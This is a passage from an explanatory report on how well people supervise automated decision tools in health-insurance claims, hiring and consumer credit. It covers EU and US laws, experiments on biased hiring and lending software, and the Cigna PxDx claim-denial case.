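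This makes competence depend on the case. A dermatologist may be an excellent doctor but lack the competence to refuse a heart operation. The AI Act's wording could support the same conclusion, but a lawyer would have to argue for it.

SB 1120 does not stop software from approving a request without a doctor, because a wrong approval rarely hurts a patient as much as a wrong refusal. The competent person can therefore spend their time on possible refusals.

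Several other states passed related laws in 2025:

| State | Main rule |
|---|---|
| Arizona (HB 2175) | A medical director must review each medical-necessity denial individually and use independent judgement |
| Maryland (HB 820) | AI may not deny, delay or change care |
| Nebraska (LB 77) | AI may not be the sole basis for a medical-necessity denial |
| Texas (SB 815) | An automated system may not make a denial, even in part |

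Nebraska's rule is the easiest to satisfy on paper, since an insurer could add a doctor's signature and say that the AI was not the only basis for its decision. Texas's rule makes this harder. Arizona's comes closest to describing what the doctor has to do, because it requires independent judgement as well as a review.

These laws share a large gap because many American employers pay for their workers' health care themselves instead of buying insurance, and federal law largely shields those plans from state insurance rules. The laws also barely address AI competence. SB 1120 requires a reviewer who understands the patient's condition, but not one who knows how often the software is wrong or how it reached its recommendation. It also sets no minimum time for each case, although insurers' doctors had reportedly spent only seconds on some denials.

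## Hiring and the management of workers

Recruiters rarely hear what became of the applicants they rejected, so they learn little from their work about their own mistakes. A radiologist, by contrast, may learn that she missed a cancer when the patient comes back. Recruiters also have less standing than judges or doctors because they hold no judicial office or licence, and the manager who bought the software may decide their pay.

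### Which tools are high-risk

Point 4 of Annex III to the AI Act covers tools for hiring and managing workers. The hiring tools include software that targets job advertisements, filters applications or evaluates candidates. The management tools include software used to make decisions about workers' terms, promotion or dismissal, to allocate tasks according to their behaviour or traits, or to monitor and evaluate their performance or behaviour.

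Under that last condition, the task-allocation rule probably excludes software that sends each order to the nearest courier, but it covers software that gives the best shifts to couriers who rarely turn work down.

In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system unlawfully cut workers' access to shifts if they had missed work, even through sickness or a strike (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). Such a rule can look fair in each individual case. A supervisor who looked at one courier would have seen a missed shift and a lower priority. To object, she would have needed to know that the system treated a sick day like any other absence.

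### What the ranking measures

A recruiter might reasonably assume that a ranking puts the best future employees first. Many rankings measure something else. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, describe a typical process. The software extracts facts from each CV, turns the CV and the job description into lists of numbers called vectors, and scores how well they match. A common score is cosine similarity:

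similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two vectors. The score is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A score of 0.82 means that the CV resembles the job description, not that the applicant has an 82% chance of doing the job well. Someone who describes the right experience in unusual words may score below someone who copied phrases from the advertisement. Other systems use a large language model to rate each applicant instead of this formula.

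The recruiter also needs to know how large a difference between scores must be to matter. If the fifth applicant scores 0.82 and the sixth 0.81, the cut-off between them may be arbitrary.

Some applicants lose out before scoring starts. Software that misreads a two-column CV could drop five years of someone's experience, and the recruiter can catch this only by comparing the extracted data with the original CV. A screening question may also remove applicants at this stage. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which 21% of companies rejected applicants without any human review.

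### Noticing a pattern

If a fifth of applicants have a gap in their employment and are as well qualified as everyone else, a fair shortlist of five will still include none of them about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). One shortlist without them therefore gives the recruiter almost no evidence of unfair selection. The chance that four fair shortlists in a row leave them out is about 1.2%, and for ten in a row it is about one in 70,000.

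A run like that is a good reason to open the files, though it doesn't prove that the ranking is unfair. Applicants with gaps might more often lack a current certificate, for example. But someone has to count results across shortlists to notice the run at all. If ten recruiters each approve one shortlist, each of them sees only a result that chance often produces.

Software could compare results across demographic groups for human supervisors, but it often doesn't. *Designing for Ethical AI* (Narayanan, 2025) examined eight widely used tools that automate much of the work of building a prediction model, which an HR department could use to make its own. Very few had a dashboard for this comparison, and most gave users no meaningful way to override decisions about fairness. An employer that builds its ranking tool this way would normally become the provider as well as the deployer, and would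 have to add the missing oversight features itself.

### The University of Washington experiment

Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington tested whether people correct a racially biased hiring tool. They recruited 575 people in the United States online and kept usable data from 528, who completed 1,526 scenarios across 16 occupations. Eight of the occupations were high-status, such as nurse practitioner, and eight were low-status, such as housekeeper.

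In each scenario, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs, and then chose three people to interview. Two candidates were White men, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men. Names and memberships of student or ethnic associations signalled race. The four men had similar qualifications, which a separate group had rated beforehand. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified and served as an attention check.

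Participants made their first choice without AI. In the other three scenarios, simulated software recommended some of the candidates, with no bias, mild bias or severe bias. The researchers took the strength of the mild bias from tests of three real language models. Under severe bias, the software recommended both candidates from one side of the racial comparison and neither from the other.

Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose either two White men or two non-White men. The table shows how often the software's recommendations favoured the White candidates, and how often participants did:

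| Software's recommendations | High-status jobs: software | High-status jobs: people | Low-status jobs: software | Low-status jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| No bias | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Mild bias for White candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Mild bias against them | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe bias for White candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
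| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

When the software was mildly biased, people's choices did not differ significantly from its recommendations. When it was severely biased, they diverged from it slightly but still followed it 85% to 91% of the time. They showed no significant racial preference without AI or with unbiased AI, so the software introduced the bias.

The four main candidates in the experiment were about equally good, so no single choice was clearly wrong. A manager who reviewed the interview lists one at a time could have approved every one.

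Scepticism about the software only partly protected participants from its bias. Among those who called the recommendations unimportant, severe bias shifted choices by only 4% on average when it followed familiar stereotypes, but equally severe bias against those stereotypes shifted them by 49%. These participants seem to have noticed and resisted only the kind of bias they expected. A course that teaches recruiters only about well-known prejudices could leave them just as likely to miss other kinds.

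Participants also took an implicit association test, which takes about five minutes. People sort words and pictures as fast as they can, and their speed indicates which ideas they associate with each other. Some participants took the test before choosing candidates and others afterwards. Those who took it first tended to make less stereotypical choices. For high-status jobs, for instance, their preference for Black candidates was 13% higher.

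This finding is weaker support for bias training than it sounds. The order of the tasks had a significant effect overall, but none of the individual comparisons was significant. The effect also depended on the status of the job, and the researchers did not find that the test reduced the software's influence on people's choices. Participants' test scores did not predict their decisions either.

Hiring experience did not seem to help either, although task expertise did help doctors and tutors. But most participants were not professional recruiters, and they had no real vacancy to fill. The researchers also discarded the 15% of original trials in which participants chose the unqualified candidate. An experiment on hiring and lending by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre gives better evidence about professionals.

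### Why agreeing is safer for the recruiter

Suppose the recruiter sees the problem and replaces someone on the shortlist with the applicant ranked 140th. If he does badly in the job, she will be blamed for choosing him. If she approves the list instead, she can blame the software when one of the top five does badly, and nobody will know if the list left out the best applicant.

Let p be the chance that an override is right, G what she personally gains if it is, and B the blame she takes if it isn't. If she considers only her own interests, she will overrule the tool when

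p·G > (1 − p)·B

If a supervisor's blame for wrongly overruling an output is ten times as large as her credit for rightly overruling one, she has to be more than 91% sure that an output is wrong before she overrules it. She would accept an output that she thinks is 80% likely to be wrong. If wrongly accepting and wrongly overruling an output did equal harm, she should overrule whenever that likelihood is above 50%. Training may help her judge how likely an output is to be wrong, but it doesn't change the credit or blame she receives.

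The AI Act gives the recruiter authority but does not expressly protect her when she uses that authority. Article 87 extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act. She could therefore be protected if she reported her employer for using the tool unlawfully, but probably not if she only rejected the tool's shortlist.

### A duty with protection attached

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, has the most developed competence duty in this field. It covers digital labour platforms, such as ride-hailing and delivery companies, that organise paid work at customers' request and use automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. Its rules on these systems protect self-employed couriers as well as employees. Article 10 deals with human oversight:

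| | AI Act, Article 26 | Platform Work Directive, Article 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty | Deployers of high-risk systems | Digital labour platforms |
| Staffing | "Necessary support" | Enough people for effective oversight and evaluation |
| Competence | Competence, training and authority | The same, including authority to override automated decisions |
| Protection for the supervisor | None stated | From dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment |
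| Looking for patterns | Monitor the system's operation | Evaluate its effects at least every two years, with workers' representatives |

The staffing rule could matter as much as the protection. A platform that gave one competent person 2,000 account suspensions a day to check would have trouble arguing that it had enough people. The regular evaluation also means that someone must review many decisions together. If it reveals a high risk of discrimination, the platform must take the steps needed to avoid such decisions in future, which may mean changing the system or ceasing to use it.

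Platforms make many decisions worth checking. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, which Simet and Bacciarelli cite, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated their account at least once. Nearly half of those workers were later cleared of wrongdoing. If half of a system's suspensions are wrong, a supervisor reduces errors as long as she is more likely to overrule a wrong suspension than a correct one. This is much easier than supervising a system that errs 1% of the time.

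The protection has limits, though. Under Article 10(5), only a human being may decide to suspend or terminate an account, but the paragraph does not require this person to be the competent, protected supervisor. Article 11 gives workers a contact person who can explain decisions. This person must also have competence, training and authority, but the article does not repeat the protection from dismissal.

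A supervisor who loses her job for overruling the system may also struggle to prove that this was the reason. Article 23 can shift the burden of proof to the platform when a courier claims to have lost work for exercising rights under the directive. As worded, this applies only to people who perform platform work, so the office staff who oversee the algorithm would have to rely on national employment law.

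The directive also requires supervisors to be competent, so a platform could reasonably argue that it may reassign one who repeatedly gets decisions wrong. This argument is relevant to employers who might object that the rule would leave them stuck with a supervisor who overrules everything. EU law treats data protection officers similarly. An employer may not dismiss them for performing their tasks, but the Court of Justice has said that this protection should not keep someone in the post who lacks the necessary professional qualities.

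### Four countries met the deadline

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the goals of the Platform Work Directive into their own law. Haász (2026) reports in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had put parts of the directive into effect. Szabová (2026) reports in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* that the Czech government has also published a draft act and expected its key provisions to start on 1 January 2027.

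The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not even published a draft. In September, the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, had asked the federal government for a bill (Eurofound, 2026).

Because of the delay, a supervisor at a private platform in Germany generally cannot enforce Article 10 against her employer. The Court of Justice can fine states that miss such deadlines, but this takes time. In 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for implementing the whistleblower protection directive late.

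Even full compliance with the rules for digital labour platforms would leave out most recruiters, because an ordinary employer that ranks applicants for an office job is not such a platform. From December 2027, its recruiter will have only the AI Act's weaker wording to rely on.

### Audits and notices

New York City took a different approach with Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023. An employer may use an automated hiring or promotion tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

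The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 20% of men and 14% of women, the women's impact ratio is 0.7. The law requires these ratios for sex, race and ethnicity, but not for age, disability or gaps in employment. It sets no minimum, so an employer may publish a low ratio and keep using the tool. The figure could, however, help someone who sues for discrimination.

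An audit can find a pattern that no single recruiter would notice. But it measures the tool's selections, and the employer does not have to give anyone the competence or authority to act on the result.

Employers can also avoid the law easily. It covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, which the city's rules define narrowly. A tool is covered only if its score is the only factor, counts for more than any other factor, or is used to overrule a conclusion that a person reached by other means. An employer can therefore skip the audit if it decides that its recruiters give enough weight to other factors. In the EU, a recruiter's involvement does not take the tool out of the high-risk category.

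Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found 18 published audits and 13 notices. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers have so much discretion over whether it applies to them. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies. The comptroller's own auditors found at least 17 possible cases in the same group.

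Colorado's 2024 AI law placed more duties on employers. They had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, assess each high-risk system every year, and tell people when they used one for an important decision. A rejected applicant could correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. The law did not require the reviewer to be trained or free to disagree with the system. In August 2025, lawmakers could not agree on how to amend the law and postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026. The law may have changed again since then, so employers should check the current version.

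### What an employer would have to answer

Punzi and colleagues turn Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act, along with its annex on technical documentation, into 488 questions about recruitment software built on another company's language model. They developed the questions with staff from the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. The questions are for providers, but an employer could not supervise such a tool properly without answers to some of them:

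| Question, in short | What the employer would need |
|---|---|
| At which stages does a person oversee the process? | Checks on the data extraction and filters as well as the final list |
| How does a recruiter learn that two scores are too close to separate? | A margin of error on the screen |
| What happens to a CV from a group on which nobody tested the tool? | A rule that someone reads it without the score |
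| Can supervisors adjust rankings outside predefined exceptions? | Working controls, and permission to use them |
| If two supervisors disagree, who settles it? | A named person, ideally one who has not seen the score |
| After a malfunction, what happens to applications already processed? | A way to find earlier rejections and read them again |

The questions on human oversight don't cover how many minutes a recruiter has for each application or what happens to her if she often disagrees with the tool, so an employer would have to add both points itself.

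Some of the questions may have no good answer. A provider that builds on a closed language model receives only general documentation from the model's developer, and the developer may change the model later. The provider can ask for more in a contract, but it may have little bargaining power. Asking the model to explain a ranking doesn't solve the problem. Punzi and colleagues warn that such explanations may be unreliable, so the recruiter might read a fluent explanation of the applicant's 140th place that has little to do with how the software ranked him. If the applicant asks, the recruiter's employer may still owe him a clear and meaningful explanation under Article 86 of the Act.

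## Credit decisions

A lender learns more about its mistakes than an employer does, because it can count the defaults, compare them with the scores and correct the formula. But it doesn't find out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so a score that is too harsh on some group can stay that way for years.

Annex III of the AI Act classifies systems that score the creditworthiness of natural persons as high-risk, unless they only detect fraud. The competence duty will cover these systems from December 2027. Banks welcomed this delay, as Clancy (2026) reports in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*. Other rules on lenders' staff already apply, though they barely address AI.

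### From score to decision

The German credit agency SCHUFA predicts what a person will do by placing them in a group of people with similar characteristics and looking at how that group behaved, as the EU's Court of Justice explains in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The score describes the group, so if 8% of people with a score of 640 default, the score cannot show which of them will.

A lender then has to turn the score into an answer. In a common arrangement, applicants well above a cut-off get the loan automatically, those well below it get a refusal, and a credit officer reads the files in between. A refused applicant can complain. People can therefore change the outcome at three points, and each calls for different knowledge:

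| Task | What the person decides | What they need to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the cut-off | Which scores lead to a loan, a refusal or a review | Default rates at each score, the cost of each kind of mistake, the effect on different groups |
| Reviewing borderline cases | Whether this applicant is a better or worse risk than the score suggests | What went into the score, what it leaves out, how much a new fact should count |
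| Handling complaints | Whether to correct the data or reverse the decision | How to trace a wrong entry, how to explain the score, who can order a new assessment |

The complaints handler may have the easiest job of the three. If the agency has recorded a debt that belongs to someone else with the same name, she can see the problem without statistics, but she only hears from people who complain.

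### Moving the cut-off

Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications for the same small loan. It earns €500 when a borrower repays and loses €4,500 when one defaults. If p is the chance of default, lending is profitable when

(1 − p) × 500 > p × 4,500

This is true whenever p is below 10%. The applicants look like this:

| Score | Applicants | Share who would default |
|---|---|---|
| 700 or more | 4,000 | 2% |
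| 660–699 | 2,000 | 5% |
| 620–659 | 2,000 | 8% |
| 580–619 | 1,000 | 15% |
| Below 580 | 1,000 | 30% |

The lender has set its cut-off at 660, so it refuses everyone who scores 620–659. A credit officer who rightly reverses one of these refusals helps one applicant and earns the lender €500. If she reversed 100 of them in a year and all the borrowers repaid, the lender would gain €50,000. Lowering the cut-off to 620 would give loans to 1,840 people who would repay and 160 who would not, and the lender would gain €200,000. To match that, the officer would have to reverse 400 refusals without a single default.

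The cut-off can also do more damage than any review. If a recession raised the default rate in that band from 8% to 12%, the gain of €200,000 would become a loss of €200,000, and 240 people would be unable to pay their debts. Whoever sets the cut-off has to know whether last year's default rates still hold.

The cut-off also matters for fairness. Suppose recent immigrants, who often have short credit histories, make up 600 of the 6,000 people above the old cut-off and 600 of the 2,000 just below it. Lowering the cut-off to include those 2,000 doubles the number of immigrants who get a loan, but raises the number of other borrowers by only 26%. An officer who reads one file at a time cannot see this difference.

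Yet the risk manager who sets the cut-off may fall outside the competence duty, like the manager who buys a hiring tool.

### The Joint Research Centre experiment

The best evidence on whether bank staff correct a biased system comes from *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The researchers tested 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, about half from banking and half from human resources.

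The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as applicants whose behaviour they could measure. Each applicant added up as many sets of four numbers as possible in five minutes, which stood in for a job. Each also played a trust game, which stood in for a loan. The applicant received 100 units of experimental money, worth €4.30. An investment turned this into 300 units, and the applicant could then return any amount to the lender, including nothing.

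The team trained two kinds of AI system on these results to predict who would do well. The "generic" system used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, while the "fair" one left out gender and nationality. In the lending task, leaving them out reduced accuracy from 91.7% to 84.5%. Both figures may be too high, because the team did not test the systems on a separate set of people.

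Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants did. Of the 1,411 professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from the fair system and 477 from the generic one. The researchers told the generic group that its system took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They told the fair group that relying on its system would avoid this.

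The two groups followed the advice equally often. Even when the system's overall grades for two applicants differed by two steps, the professionals chose the one with the better grade only about 55% of the time. Tossing a coin would have given 50%. Still, the advice changed the pattern of their choices:

| Advice | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| None | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair system | No clear preference | Bias no smaller |
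| Generic system | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

German professionals preferred German applicants and Italian professionals preferred Italian ones, a home bias that the averages for nationality don't show. The fair system gave nationality no weight, but the professionals could still act on their own preferences in their decisions.

Most participants would have earned significantly more by following either system every time. They rejected a lot of good advice, yet the generic system's bias still influenced them. Gaudeul and colleagues describe the main problem as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. A bank that measured only how often its staff disagreed with the software would mistake this aversion for good independent judgment. By contrast, volunteers in the University of Washington's hiring experiment followed a severely biased tool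 at least 85% of the time.

The experiment is limited because returning €4 to a stranger is very different from repaying a car loan, and real credit officers usually compare an applicant with a cut-off rather than with another applicant. The professionals also could not ask for a payslip or call anyone, so they had little chance to find something the system had missed.

Thirteen of the participants later joined interviews and workshops. They saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even where these conflicted with their own idea of fairness. They thought they were better than AI at judging individual circumstances and "soft" qualities, such as how someone came across in an interview. But they said they rarely learned whether their decisions had been right, and nobody had told them clearly when to override the AI.

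The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), recommends giving staff guidelines on when to override, a way to record their reasons, and data on their own performance and biases. It also recommends that organisations monitor the final decisions for discrimination, since testing the software alone would miss any bias that staff add. This last recommendation is probably the most useful for a lender, because an employer looking at 1,200 decisions might detect a home bias that a credit officer cannot see in 12 of her own.

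A lender that asks officers to explain why they overrode the score should also ask them to explain some decisions that followed it, so that the paperwork does not discourage overrides.

### When the score is the decision

A lender refused a loan to a German woman, whom the court papers call OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose which factors it used or how it weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

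Hesse's data protection authority rejected her complaint, and she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. They can also ask for meaningful information about the logic behind such a decision. The court saw a gap in the law. If only the bank made a decision, SCHUFA did not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

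In December 2023, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the underlying finding that an insufficient score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". Such scoring is prohibited unless an exception applies, according to the Court's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (CJEU, 2023). The Court left the judges in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law contained a valid exception.

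The judgment sets no standard of competence for the lender's staff. Its effect is indirect, because the legal status of the agency's score now depends on how they use it. If a credit officer refuses nearly everyone with a low score, the agency has in effect already decided, even though a person at the bank signed the letter. For the decision to be the bank's own, the officer needs evidence besides the score, such as income and expenses, knowledge of what the score already includes, and permission to lend to someone with a low score.

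A regulator that judged a lender by how many low-scoring applicants it approves would be using a crude test, and the Court did not set a percentage. A 97% refusal rate among these applicants could come from officers who never open the file, or from careful officers who find that the score is usually right. The lender could also improve its figure by approving a few of them at random, which would help neither the lender nor the borrowers who then defaulted.

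### Consumer credit rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), the Consumer Credit Directive, gives applicants a right to a human that doesn't depend on who made the decision. Under Article 18(8), it is enough that the creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data. The applicant can then ask the lender for:

- a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing
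- a chance to give their own point of view
- a review of both the assessment and the decision

A lender that rejects an application must tell the applicant without delay. If the assessment was automated, the lender must also tell the applicant about the right to a human assessment and how to contest the decision.

The complaints handler has to explain the logic of a score that an outside agency may have produced and may want to keep secret, so her employer should obtain the explanation from the agency before anyone asks for it. She also can't approve a loan out of sympathy, because Article 18(6) allows the lender to provide credit only if the assessment indicates that the consumer is likely to meet the obligations. In a useful review, she therefore looks for facts that change the forecast, such as a new job or a debt the applicant has already paid off.

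Article 33 of the European Union's directive requires lenders' staff to have, and keep up to date, an appropriate level of knowledge and competence in designing, offering and granting credit, and in consumer rights. It is stricter than the AI Act in one respect, because member states must set minimum requirements. Authorities can also demand evidence from lenders. But the article mentions neither AI nor scoring. An officer could know every loan product and consumer right without knowing that a score of 640 means an 8% chance of default. A member state could close this gap by adding credit scores to its minimum requirements.

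The directive covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000, including many "buy now, pay later" schemes, but not mortgages. Its rules have applied since 20 November 2026, as Χαλδούπης (2026) reports in *Ενισχυμένη προστασία καταναλωτών στα δάνεια*. Member states have to write them into national law, and the European Commission opened proceedings against 23 states for failing to report that they had fully done so, according to CNA's *EU infringements against Cyprus on tax and consumer credit agreements*. In October the Commission gave Spain two months to adapt its rules, according to Qué!'s *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar la normativa de créditos* (2026). Where the national law is missing, an applicant will generally struggle to enforce the new rights against a private lender.

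### Effective challenge in American banks

The US Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) uses the term "effective challenge" for checking the model itself. Under the guidance, the people who do this need enough expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get it changed.

Expertise and standing correspond roughly to the competence and authority in Article 26(2) of the AI Act. The Act does not mention independence, which would matter at a bank where the supervisor's bonus depends on how many loans she approves. Effective challenge also applies from a model's development to its monitoring, so it could cover the choice of cut-off.

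However, the guidance is not binding. Regulators issued it in April 2026 to replace the 2011 version, and they say banks will not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply. They can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and it does not cover generative or agentic AI. One of the regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). The regulators plan to ask for information on how banks use AI.

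The guidance also has a different aim from the AI Act. It defines model risk by the possible adverse financial consequences of models, so it focuses mainly on losses from bad loans and bad forecasts. A model that wrongly refuses 1,840 good borrowers costs a bank some profit, but the bank may never notice, and the harm to those applicants is not the guidance's main focus.

### Loan officers who can change the machine's answer

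Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, ran a randomised experiment with 428 companies that sell to other businesses on credit. They all used a platform that scored their customers and recommended a credit limit for each. Half of the companies received a slider that let them raise or lower the recommendation to reflect their "expertise and private information". The data covered close to 500,000 borrowers.

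Lenders with the slider increased their departures from the recommended limits by 18% more than the others did. On average their customers' later payments and credit scores improved more too, but the benefit depended on the kind of customer:

| Borrower | Lenders with the slider, compared with the rest |
|---|---|
| Private firms with no public accounts or social media | Lower credit risk |
| Public firms, and private firms on social media | No clear difference |
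| Firms that several lenders were competing for | Higher credit risk, but more sales |

The first two rows suggest that people help when they know something the model does not. The third is harder to judge because the apparent error in the credit figures may have been a sensible commercial choice by lenders to accept more risk to win customers. The experiment was short, and Costello sat on the advisory board of the company that runs the platform.

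In a much larger experiment, described in *Rise of the Machines* by Mark Jansen, Hieu Nguyen and Amin Shams, a big American car lender randomly sent applications to automated or human underwriting. The experiment covered 2 million applications in 40 states, according to CUInsight's *A tale of two intelligences*. The loans the machine underwrote made 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate than those people underwrote. People did about as well as the machine on simple, low-risk loans, but much worse on risky and complicated ones.

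This raises doubts about the usual arrangement, in which the machine handles the easy cases and a person the difficult ones. However, the experiment compared people with a machine and did not test people who could see the machine's answer first. Incentives also seem to explain part of the gap, since it was larger at thresholds where the underwriters' interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's.

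Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, examined a company in Zhejiang, China, that makes small-business loans. Its staff decided alone until 2020, AI decided alone from 2021 to mid-2023, and since then loan officers have decided after seeing the AI's recommendation. The officers added more profit when they used more "soft" information, which is hard to put into a database, and less when their own interests interfered. According to *AI-assisted Lending*, a set of comments on the study, the officers wrote down business prospects, family support, referrals, and explanations for lawsuits or odd cash flows.

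Encouraging officers to disagree may also help. In a field experiment by Tian Lu, loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically, according to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). General reminders to be sceptical did little for the students and volunteers who sorted images in an earlier experiment. The results may differ because loan officers have something to check the advice against.

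Three of these four studies show that people add something useful to credit decisions, but two of the four concern loans to businesses, which mostly fall outside the AI Act's high-risk category. A consumer who wants €3,000 for a washing machine and a sofa has less to explain than a business does, and the lender has less reason to pay someone to consider the explanation.

### How much discretion to allow

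The case for discretion is that a credit officer may know facts the model lacks. Suppose an applicant missed three payments while he was in hospital and has since gone back to work. The score reflects the missed payments but not the reason for them, so an officer who has seen a letter from the hospital can better predict whether he will repay. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, add that a person can bring empathy and attention to context, which they count as a form of fairness. They also note the familiar objections that supervisors may rely too much on the system, or lack the time or knowledge to challenge it.

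The argument against discretion is that two officers may treat the same file differently, and the differences may depend on nationality or gender, as they did in the Joint Research Centre's experiment. A score at least gives applicants with identical data the same result.

Soft information and bias are also hard to separate. A referral from an existing customer may predict repayment quite well, but immigrants are less likely to get one. Family support may also predict repayment, but it favours people whose relatives have money. An officer who considers this information may improve the lender's forecasts while making its lending less fair. Training her to recognise prejudice would not settle whether she should be allowed to use it.

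It is easier to check an officer's approvals than her refusals. If she lends to 100 people with scores of 580–619 and only 8 default, when the scores predicted 15, she probably knows something useful, though the result could occasionally be luck. If she refuses 100 people whom the score would have approved, nobody will ever see whether they would have repaid. A lender could therefore let one officer approve a loan against the score, provided she records the information the model lacked, but require a second officer to review the application, without seeing the first one's answer, before refusing a loan that the score would approve.

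## When human oversight is only cover

A second officer who must review every loan refusal protects borrowers only if she reads the file. If she signs without reading it, her review does not reduce the lender's errors. This is nominal oversight, in which a person formally approves outputs but in practice cannot or does not change them.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that oversight is nominal. Suppose a system is wrong 1% of the time, and a careful supervisor catches half of its errors without ever overruling a right answer. She approves 99.5% of the outputs, while someone who reads nothing approves 100%. Over 200 decisions, they differ by about one approval. How much time the supervisor has, what happens to her when she disagrees, and what her employer gains from her signature usually reveal more than her approval rate.

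### Three thousand refusals an hour

In March 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, had refused over 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022. Internal documents showed that they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna's PxDx software compared each claim with a list of the tests that Cigna accepted for each illness and flagged the mismatches. Former employees said that doctors then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said that signing 50 took only 10 seconds.

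Matching claims against a list hardly needs AI, but the doctors were in the same position as anyone who approves a machine's output. At an average of 1.2 seconds per claim, they spent a total of 100 hours on all 300,000. If reading a file properly takes three minutes, they had time to read at most one in 150. They may have reviewed some claims carefully, but that would have left even less time for the rest.

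One of the refused claims was for a $350 blood test that confirmed a patient's vitamin D deficiency. When the patient, a physician, appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read the records and found the test had been necessary, and Cigna then paid.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that nobody went without care, because the reviews took place after treatment. Its fullest reply is in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which it filed in a federal court in California jointly with the patients suing it. There Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says that its doctors checked the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and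 other basic information submitted with the claim before approving a denial. Even this account does not mention the patient's medical records, which settled the dispute over the blood test.

The lawsuit has not established who is right. In March 2025, the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) from the US District Court for the Eastern District of California threw out the patients' claims for unpaid benefits. The court also found that the claims of three of the six named patients had never gone through PxDx. But it let part of the case continue, because Cigna's plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that a doctor who used the algorithm kept this promise. The court disagreed, holding that the plan's plain language did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the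 button".

At that stage a judge must assume the patients' allegations are true. Discovery, in which the two sides exchange evidence, came next. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), two named patients remained in August 2026 and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. The parties proposed that the patients file their argument for a class action by 29 October 2026 and that Cigna answer in January 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

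The court relied on what Cigna had promised its customers, not on any rule about AI. It would be harder to hold an insurer accountable for the same 1.2-second reviews if its plan promised only "a review".

### What disagreement costs the supervisor

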